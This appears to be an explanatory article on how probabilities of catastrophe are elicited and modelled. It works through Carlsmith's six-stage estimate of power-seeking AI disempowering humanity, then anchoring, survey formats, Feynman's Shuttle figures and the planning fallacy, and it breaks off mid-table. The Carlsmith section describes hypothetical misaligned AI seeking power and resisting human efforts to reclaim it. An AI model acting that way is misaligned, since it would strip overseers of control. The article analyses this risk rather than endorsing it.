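# Numerical estimates of catastrophic risk: how they are modelled, revised and reported

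## Numerical risk estimates and a worked example

A numerical estimate of catastrophic risk is the probability that a person or organisation assigns to a disastrous event, such as a reactor meltdown, the loss of a spacecraft with its crew, or the permanent loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). For some disasters, the estimator can use past data. Engineers know roughly how often a given type of valve sticks, for example, because they have observed thousands of valves. Other disasters have never happened, and a few could happen only once because no one would survive them.

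People often estimate the probability of a catastrophic event by breaking it into parts, assigning a probability to each part and multiplying. They often then change the result after seeing it. Whether this revision is sensible or a kind of cheating depends partly on what the estimate means.

### Frequency and credence

The word "probability" covers at least two ideas, and they come apart badly when an event cannot repeat.

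One is frequency. An insurer might give a certain class of drivers a 3% chance of making a claim this year because about 3 in every 100 of them claimed last year. The simplest version of this idea, finite frequentism, defines the probability of an attribute as the share of cases in some group that have it. This definition has trouble with a coin tossed exactly once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), because the share of heads is then either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. This is called the problem of the single case, and it affects any event that can happen only once, such as a particular presidential election. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted the consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one named person. By that standard, a probability of AI catastrophe is also meaningless.

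The other idea is degree of belief, which philosophers call credence. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of someone who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, but "50% heads" is still reasonable to say, because the 50% describes the person's ignorance of how it landed. Similarly, a credence in a future catastrophe expresses how strongly somebody believes that the event will happen, given what they know, and it doesn't require a series of repeated catastrophes.

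The usual way to measure the strength of a belief comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined a person's probability for an event by the price at which they would buy or sell a bet on it. Someone with a credence of 5% thinks 5 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. For catastrophes this can only be a thought experiment. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, but he probably could not have collected the money. Later writers therefore ask only what price a person *regards* as fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

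The betting picture also shows why credences have to obey some rules. Suppose a football fan gives United a 30% chance of winning the league and City a 30% chance, but gives only 50% to "United or City". A friend can buy the "United or City" ticket from him for 50 pence and sell him the two separate tickets for 30 pence each. Whoever wins the league, the payouts cancel and the friend keeps 10 pence. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against a person whose credences follow the ordinary laws of probability. But a person can obey all these laws and still be 99.9% sure of something absurd.

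The statistician David Spiegelhalter thinks there is usually no correct number for the fan, or the person worried about AI, to aim at. At the start of *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), he writes that any numerical probability is constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions, and that in most circumstances it does not estimate an underlying true quantity. De Finetti had earlier said, more bluntly, that probability does not exist. In *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, Costa (2026) interprets this narrowly, as rejecting only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world. Timothy Williamson, by contrast, holds that a body of evidence supports a hypothesis to some degree regardless of what anyone believes, so a credence could be wrong by failing to match the evidence. He declines to give a procedure for measuring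 that degree, which limits how much his view can help someone choose a number.

### Conditional probability and calibration

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The chance that a fair die shows a 1 is one in six. The chance that it shows a 1, given that it shows an odd number, is one in three, because the assumption leaves only 1, 3 and 5. In symbols, with a vertical bar for "given":

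P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Estimators mostly rearrange the formula to find the chance that two things both happen, which is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first: P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). Say a friend has a 70% chance of getting Friday off, and a 60% chance of coming to a concert if she gets it. The chance that she gets the day off and comes is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. Longer chains work the same way, as long as each new probability is conditional on all the earlier events.

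If the friend cannot come without the day off, 42% is also her overall chance of being at the concert. It is easy to multiply 70% by this overall 42% by mistake, which gives 29%. That is too low because it counts the uncertainty about Friday twice.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often such events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she said "30%". In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey applied this idea to a person who believes yellow toadstools are unwholesome. The best degree of belief for him to have that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

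Frequencies no longer define the probability here, but they can still test the forecaster. The test needs many forecasts. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2070, that will be some evidence against a person who said 90%, but almost no evidence for favoring a person who said 2% over one who said 5%. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

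### Direct judgement and explicit models

People arrive at a credence in a complicated event in two broad ways. In a direct judgement, a person considers the whole event and names a number, as in "I'd say it's a bit under even that she comes to the concert." In an explicit model, the person lists the parts, gives each a number and states a rule for combining the numbers, as with the day off and the concert above.

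The model still depends on judgement. With no record of past Fridays, the 70% and the 60% are direct judgements too, only about smaller questions. But a model can help people find where they disagree. Two people whose estimates are 42% and 20% have little to discuss if they have only those numbers, but by comparing models they may find that they agree about the concert and disagree about the friend's boss.

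### Carlsmith's model of 2021

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosophy-trained researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published an explicit model of this kind for a much larger event. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems were to permanently take power away from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. By an existential catastrophe he meant, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. He chose 2070 because many readers could expect to live to see whether his claims came true.

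The worry behind the model is that a capable AI system with the wrong objectives might seek power, such as money, computing resources or influence, because power is useful for almost any goal, and might try to keep it when people tried to take it back. In a talk in March 2022, Carlsmith contrasted this with a plane crash, after which the plane just sits there. He called a system "misaligned" when it does something unintended because its objectives are wrong. His example was an employee who steals the firm's money in a clever way. That employee is competent but misaligned, whereas one who gives a bad presentation lacks competence.

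The model has six stages, each a claim about the world by 2070. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier claims being true.

1. **It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of system: 65%.** Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and it understands the world well enough to see what power would do for those plans. Carlsmith took the number from his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers with other forecasts to substitute theirs.
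2. **There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.** He expected many useful tasks to need planning and a good grasp of the world. The remaining 20% came mostly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do the work instead.
3. **It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.** Developers who train a system select it for good behaviour on some measure and do not directly control its objectives. On the other side, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, and half a century is a long time to make progress.
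4. **Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage in total: 65%.** Warning signs would probably come first, and companies and governments have every reason to avoid mistakes on that scale. But he expected the less careful developers to go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest.
5. **This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity: 40%.** A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, by his reckoning, which is a very long way from the end of human control.
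6. **That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe: 95%.** Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought about this one very much.

The multiplication goes as follows. The last column shows how much probability leaves the chain at each stage, because the story stops there.

| Stage | Number, given the earlier stages | Running product | Leaves the chain here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 35% |
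| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and thought he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit all six stages.

The first three stages remove nearly four fifths of the probability, which covers futures where the systems never arrive, where few people want them, or where safe ones are not so much harder to make. The total is more sensitive to some stages than to others. Raising stage 6 from 95% to certainty increases the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while doubling either of the 40% figures doubles it to a little over 10%.

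Each number is conditional on the earlier stages, which is easy to forget. The 40% at stage 5 is the chance that AI disempowers humanity if misaligned systems are already in use and have already done a trillion dollars of damage, a future in which Carlsmith thought that things were "looking dire". The model's overall probability of disempowerment by 2070, as seen from 2021, is 5.4%. Someone who mistakenly used the overall probability for each stage would multiply together the numbers in the "running product" column and get about 0.003%, or roughly 1 in 38,000. That calculation would count the doubt about whether the systems are feasible six times.

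Conditions can also change an estimate in subtler ways. In an appendix, Carlsmith tried a version of the argument without the separate stage about incentives, and lowered his figure for the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35%. The figure no longer assumed strong incentives to build these systems, and he reasoned that without such incentives, fewer of the unsafe ones would look attractive enough to deploy.

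All six figures are Carlsmith's credences. In an earlier report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), he also described his probabilities as credences, not claims about objective frequencies. In 2021 he called his numbers subjective and unstable and asked readers to hold them very lightly. He gave them anyway because he thought they conveyed his beliefs better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made it easier for people to disagree usefully.

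The model rests on one person's view of AI progress in the spring of 2021, and its 5% estimate is no guide to how large the risk is today. In May 2022, thirteen months after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%.

The note gives a new total but no new numbers for the six stages, which is odd because the total is their product. If the old total was wrong, then at least one of the stage numbers was wrong or the list of stages left something out. Someone who can see that the total is too low without first finding the faulty stage must be using information from outside the model. It is then fair to ask what the model was for, and which of the two totals deserves more trust.

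## How people choose a number for an event without a track record

Carlsmith assigned 40% to one stage of his model and 65% to another without any past AI catastrophes to count. He drew on arguments and a few comparisons, and turned his sense of how likely each claim seemed into a figure. Anyone who estimates the probability of an unprecedented event has to do something similar.

A person generally starts by recalling whatever seems relevant to the question, perhaps an argument, a near miss or a film. This leaves an impression that is often closer to words than to numbers, such as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". They then look for a number to match, usually by starting from one they have already seen and moving up or down until it stops feeling wrong, and round the result. If other people will see the answer, they may adjust it again because of how it will sound. Few people go through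 all these steps in order or notice themselves doing it, but factors other than evidence can influence the answer at every step.

The way a question is asked can affect the number people give. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked about future AI in two ways. One version asked for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent person's answers to both would fit a single curve, but the survey reports that the researchers did not treat the two versions as equivalent. Asking for a number at all may also change what people think about. According to Zimmer (2013), in *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, people who made forecasts in words used qualitative as well as quantitative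 knowledge.

### Anchors and round numbers

Psychologists call a starting number an anchor when it shifts the final answer towards itself. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

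Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. They found the same pattern in arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have done the first few multiplications and then raised the result by far too little.

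Anchoring has replicated well. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues reported the results of Many Labs, a project that repeated psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Its four anchoring questions came from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman. Before estimating the height of Mount Everest, for example, some participants were told that it is taller than 2,000 feet and others that it is shorter than 45,500 feet. The anchors had large effects on all four questions. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, which carries no information about African countries, these anchors came from true statements, and someone who knows little about mountains might reasonably take a hint from them.

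Most people know enough about mountains to limit how far an anchor can shift their estimates. They know much less about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the obvious starting points are other people's estimates. When Carlsmith discussed his draft online in 2021, he listed the three public estimates that came most readily to his mind, which were 10%, 5% and 5%. His own estimate was also 5%. He may have anchored on the others, but people who have read the same arguments may also reach similar numbers independently, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which happened.

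Rounding matters more than it seems to. All six of Carlsmith's stage figures are multiples of five. If he rounded each one from a more exact feeling, each could be off by up to 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Multiplying the six lowest values gives 3.9%, and multiplying the six highest gives 6.6%, so rounding alone could move his total by about a quarter. He could hardly have avoided this, because few people can feel the difference between 40% and 41%. Rounding is a much bigger problem for small probabilities, because a person who rounds to the nearest 5% has to report a 2% risk as zero.

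Researchers have tried to avoid round numbers by letting people mark a point on a line, but other things then influence the answer. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes using this method with medical experts who had to supply a large set of conditional probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The line was labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the experts were uncomfortable with how little it gave them to go by. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks so that they looked nice. The researchers also asked them to imagine a hundred patients with certain characteristics, but the cancer is rare in the Netherlands and the experts struggled to picture so many. They also had trouble with lotteries, in which a person compares a bet on the event with a bet at known odds, because some of the situations were rare or unethical and very hard to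 imagine. A person estimating the chance of human extinction has even less to picture than these specialists, who were answering questions about their own field.

### What people mean by 50%

In ordinary speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean either that two outcomes are equally likely or that the speaker has no idea. In a 1999 paper called *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some people who answer "50" to a probability question aren't giving a probability.

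People who answer 50% because they don't know can badly distort an average. Suppose 70 people think a disaster has a 2% chance and another 30 write 50% for this reason. The mean is 16.4%, which none of them believes. The median is still 2%, which is one reason to prefer medians when reporting such surveys.

Some researchers try to prevent the confusion with instructions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely as not, more than 50% means it is more likely than not, and so on. These instructions explain what the numbers mean, but respondents who have no idea how likely the event is still have to give an answer.

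Knowing nothing about an event is not enough to justify giving it a probability of 50%, or any other number. The argument for 50% is that if there are two possibilities and no reason to favour either, each should get half. But the number of possibilities depends on how somebody has divided them up. A person who knows nothing about the century ahead could give 50% to "AI causes a catastrophe" and 50% to "it doesn't". Faced with a list that reads "AI causes a catastrophe, a pandemic does, a war does, nothing does", the same person would give AI 25%, despite having learned nothing new.

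### Very small probabilities

People have trouble telling very small probabilities apart. One in 1,000 is one person in a village, and one in 1,000,000 is one person in a large city. The second risk is a thousand times smaller, but most people would call both "tiny". In *#200*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), said that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

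People rarely learn from experience that their estimate of a small risk was wrong. Someone who faces a 1-in-1,000 risk a thousand times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it happen, and could not then tell it from a 1-in-1,000,000 risk. Feedback is even worse for existential risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

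When people misjudge rare dangers, they tend to guess too high. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how often various causes kill. People severely overestimated deaths from rare causes and severely underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. Yudkowsky attributes these errors to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

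Random error can produce much the same pattern without any help from vivid examples. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) treats human probability judgement as correct reasoning with noise added. In this account a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but has a small chance, d, of misreading each case as its opposite. If P is the true proportion, the average estimate will be:

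average estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

If d is 1%, an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 gets an average estimate of about 1.1%, and an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000,000 gets 1.0%. The estimates are almost the same, despite the thousandfold difference in probability, because nearly all the occurrences the person "remembers" are errors. An event with a probability of 90% gets a slightly low estimate of 89.2%. The paper's experiments used familiar events such as rain and wind in Ireland, and people have no remembered extinctions to count. But the example shows how a careful person could report a risk of about 1% when the true risk is far smaller.

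Experienced forecasters also have trouble with very small probabilities, and some of them err in the other direction. In 2022 FRI ran a tournament (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*) for specialists and "superforecasters", who have strong records on short-range questions. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the results, found that 13 of 161 predictions were at or below 1.28 × 10⁻¹³, or about 1 in 8 trillion. Some were exactly zero, and most of those zeros came from superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind. The analysis supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low", which is probably right, but readers can't tell whether they meant one in a million or one in a trillion.

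### The extinction survey in two formats

FRI also asked the public some of the tournament's questions and got two very different sets of answers from the same pool of people.

The sample was 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the project with FRI. Answering in percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would cause its extinction by then. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). Karger joked that his first thought was whether the researchers had learned anything by asking the superforecasters and experts.

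FRI then asked members of the same sample again in a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe by 2100. The median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians were lower than the earlier ones by factors of 750,000 and 600,000 respectively.

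FRI switched from percentages to odds and changed the examples at the same time, so either change could have caused the fall. Percentages may draw people towards the range from 1 to 99, and a list that includes lightning and the presidency may draw them towards numbers in the millions. A cleaner test would separate the two changes, with one group seeing the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another answering in the 1-in-X format after seeing only examples of common events, such as the roll of a die.

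FRI tried part of this by cutting the least likely events from the list and asking again, and several participants chose the lowest number that was left. Karger thought they might be very badly calibrated, or might be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" is closer to the phrase "very unlikely" than to a measurement, and the same may have been true of "2%". Karger's other example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As he recalled, she said that she had to be an optimist and then answered "maybe like 15%".

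Part of the gap may also come from how risky an event feels in each format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "a 5% chance" as less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20". Someone using the "1 in X" format would therefore have to choose a smaller probability to express the same mild worry. This would produce a difference in the direction FRI observed, but it seems unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000.

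The survey gives good reason not to treat the public's 2% as a settled belief about AI or cite it as independent support for the experts' 3%. It doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth. It also doesn't show how far the specialists' answers would have moved, because at the time of the interview FRI had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Many of them had thought about these risks before and probably had firmer views, so a smaller shift is a fair guess. But a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change their answer by a factor of 600.

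Reference examples can help when they provide relevant information. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning because of allergies, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000, but that he didn't know whether the method works on average. Because questions like this have known answers, researchers can use them to test which formats produce accurate small numbers. In 2024 his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment. Its early results suggested that some formats work better than others, though they came from only a few hundred people.

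### Feynman's Space Shuttle figures

A person's job can influence their estimate as much as the format can. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA management. He pointed out that if management was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

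The appendix also gives four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was much closer to management's than to the consultant's, so the disagreement wasn't simply between engineers and managers. The two lowest figures came from the company that built the engine and the managers responsible for the whole programme. Four estimates can't prove that people's interests explain the gap, but differences in hardware can't explain it either, because all four were for the same engines.

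The space shuttle had more of a track record than AI does, because solid-fuel rockets had already flown nearly 2,900 times. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, found that 121 of those flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought the failure rate might be 1 in 50 for mature designs and below 1 in 100 with special care, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability *is* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be.

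NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 on each flight, the probability of at least two losses in 135 flights is about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the probability is about one in a million. The number of flights is small, and they weren't identical trials because NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after 1986, but no plausible correction for those changes would make the managers' figure credible.

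Feynman concluded that NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", and left open whether it did so for internal or external consumption. The managers may have believed the number or felt they had to say it, and an outsider who sees only the figure can't easily tell which.

### Reputation and the case for moderate numbers

The same suspicion came up in 2021, when Carlsmith posted a draft of his report on an online forum and invited comments. One commenter thought that 5% was too low and suspected that social pressure was part of why such estimates were generally low. He believed he had seen this happen several times. Someone privately thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25% or 70% but worries about looking like a crackpot, so they find a way to justify a number between 1% and 10%, which lets them say that disaster is unlikely but serious enough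 to work on. He admitted that it was rude to open with a psychological explanation, and said he didn't know whether it applied to Carlsmith.

He also pointed out that a person who gives 5% to a catastrophe by 2070 is 95% confident that it won't happen, which he thought was a great deal of confidence to have about such an uncertain subject. He asked what evidence would raise the figure above about 6% if the evidence available in 2021 couldn't.

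He also criticised a 2017 summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1% and 10%. He believed that most researchers at the leading AI safety groups would give more than 10% to a closely related claim. He argued that if AI is very hard to forecast, the range should be wider, and there would be no reason for it to fit neatly between 1% and 10%.

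Restating a 5% chance of catastrophe as 95% confidence that it won't happen is correct arithmetic, and it can alert a reader who took 5% to mean there was no need to worry. But it doesn't show that 5% is too low, because any low probability can be restated this way. An engineer who gives a shuttle a 1% chance of being lost is 99% confident that it will return, and that alone is no reason for her to raise her estimate. Carlsmith made a similar point in his reply. Being so confident that a particular thing won't destroy humanity can sound strange, he wrote, but it sounds strange whatever the thing is. He therefore thought people had to look at the evidence for the particular danger. The commenter himself accepted that careful study can lead to high confidence that something won't happen.

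Another participant gave a more positive reason for low numbers. Most things as specific as people building an AI system that permanently disempowers them never happen, so "it happens" and "it doesn't happen" should not be treated as equally likely by default. He thought people take this possibility seriously only because of an argument, so they should ask how likely the argument is to be right. Somebody who gives the argument a 10% chance of being right, and thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance if it is, gets 5% from that route. A person who reaches a low number this way may be extremely uncertain and not at all embarrassed.

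The argument about width is stronger, but it applies to a range and not directly to a single best guess. Anyone who gives a range from 1% to 10% is claiming something about which estimates are reasonable, and knowing little is a bad reason to give a narrow range. It is a reason to extend the range downwards as well as upwards. Carlsmith was open about his uncertainty, and said that his own low-end and high-end inputs gave anything from about 0.1% to about 40%.

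Whether a wider range should also raise the best guess depends on how it widens. A person who thinks 5% could equally well be three points too high or three points too low has no reason to change the estimate. But if they think it is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low, the possibilities are 5%, 0.5% and 50%, which average 18.5%. The average rises because there is more room for error above 5% than below it. This supports the commenter, as long as the person really does think 50% is as plausible as 0.5%.

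Social pressure can also push numbers up. People who think the risk is high are more likely to go into AI safety, as another commenter noted, so the field's estimates would tend to be high even if everybody reported theirs honestly. Within such a group, a very low number might be awkward to say aloud. Carlsmith acknowledged the dangers of lowballing to avoid looking alarmist and of highballing to err on the side of caution, and said he had tried to do neither. He also separated his best guess from the question of what to prepare for. A government can plan for a 10% risk as a precaution without anyone claiming that 10% is their best guess.

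## How building a probability model resembles planning

Carlsmith started with the world of 2021 and imagined, step by step, how it could lead to a catastrophe. A student planning an essay similarly imagines how to get from an empty page to a finished draft. Both ask whether each step will lead to the next, and both may learn from the exercise even if events turn out differently. Some steps also depend on choices that people have not made yet.

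Psychologists know a lot about how plans go wrong, and people who build risk models probably share some of planners' habits. The analogy has limits, because research on planning mostly concerns essays, repairs and building projects, and nobody can check directly how well it carries over to events that have never happened.

### The planning fallacy

In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Most people know that projects like this run late, yet expect their own to go to plan. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy.

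Kahneman and Tversky explained planning errors by the kind of information people use. A student predicting when she will finish her thesis can consider details of the thesis itself, such as the two chapters left, a free weekend coming up and a supervisor who reads quickly. Psychologists call this the inside view. She can also ask how long similar students took to finish similar theses, which is the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people planning their own work mostly take the inside view and neglect what happened to similar projects.

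Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave three submission dates: a best guess, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and one assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

| Prediction | Average | Students who finished by then |
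|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average. This average excludes four students who still hadn't finished when the records ended two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. More than half missed even the date they had predicted if everything went badly.

Students who expected to take longer than the others still generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A risk modeller could likewise underestimate every danger but rank the larger ones above the smaller ones.

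The students also seem to have believed their forecasts. In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked people how sure they were of finishing their academic projects on time. On average they were 74% sure, but they finished 37% of the projects on time. In a third study, students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about things that might go wrong, and 7% were about past projects.

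Remembering the past was not enough to correct this overoptimism. In a fourth study, 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer assignment. One group first recalled when they had usually finished similar work, which was about a day before the deadline. Their predictions were still nearly as overoptimistic as those of a group that had recalled nothing. Another group also described how they could finish the new assignment at their usual time. On average, those students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days.

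But their individual predictions were still wrong by about two days on average, as in the other groups. The predictions had only become as likely to be too late as too early. An outside view may correct a general tendency to guess too low or too high without showing which particular guesses are wrong.

*Backward planning* reports that later studies found people underestimate how long many kinds of personal, academic and work-related tasks will take. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a common remedy called reference-class forecasting, in which the planner collects similar projects, works out how their results were distributed, and compares the new project with them. Ullian's count of solid-fuel rocket failures was a simple version of this method, and NASA officials objected that a crewed vehicle was different.

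People usually say that about their own projects, and sometimes they are right. With AI, it is hard to choose the comparison group. A modeller could compare advanced AI with earlier inventions, with past predictions of the end of the world, or with cases where a more capable species displaced a less capable one. These groups would give very different answers, and counting cases can't show which group is right. Because the outside view is so hard to construct, the modeller is likely to rely heavily on the inside view, as the students did.

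### What happens when people imagine the details

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then considered the result it had imagined more likely than the other group did.

Adding details to a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability, although it should lower them. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though the second event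 can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways for the first to happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

People also give more probability to a category when they see its contents listed. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their trees listed reasons a car might not start. In one experiment, experienced mechanics gave an average probability of 22% that the cause was something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. When the tree listed some of those other causes separately, such as the starting and ignition systems, their probabilities added up to 44%. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but gave them too little weight when the diagram left them out.

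Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in 1994, called support theory. In this theory, people judge a *description* of an event, and each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the only two possibilities, then:

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

The theory's other main claim is that splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support. Suppose the named causes of a car's failure have a support of 3 and "something else" has a support of 1, which gives "something else" a probability of 1/4. If a mechanic splits it into three particular faults with a support of 1 each, their combined probability is 3/6, or one half, though nothing about the car has changed. When Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death, students put the chance that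 a random death was from natural causes at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

Longer lists don't always produce higher estimates. In later experiments, splitting a category into unlikely examples sometimes lowered its judged probability, perhaps because people then thought mainly about those examples.

The effect on a model also depends on what the modeller splits. The estimate tends to rise when the modeller lists several ways for a catastrophe to happen and adds their probabilities, but it can fall when the modeller lists several steps that must all happen and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith multiplied a single chain of steps, and his small allowance for other scenarios resembles the mechanics' "something else". He might have made it larger if he had written those scenarios out, but the mechanics' results can't show that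 a larger number would have been more accurate.

### What a model is good for besides its total

People often attribute the saying "Plans are useless, but planning is essential" to Dwight Eisenhower. In a 1957 speech he gave a slightly different version, which he said he had heard long before in the Army. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the saying in *How Planning Helps* and suggests why it might be true.

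Hanson thinks people rely too much on complicated plans and would often do better to try something, see what happens and adjust. But trial and error only works if people pay attention to the right things. A baker whose bread keeps failing learns little from baking twenty more loaves if she never notes the oven temperature. Hanson argues that planning helps because it makes people think about which variables to track, and that it can do this even when the plan's predictions are poor.

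Something similar is true of risk models. Suppose a second person fills in Carlsmith's six stages with different numbers:

| Stage | Carlsmith | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 95% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
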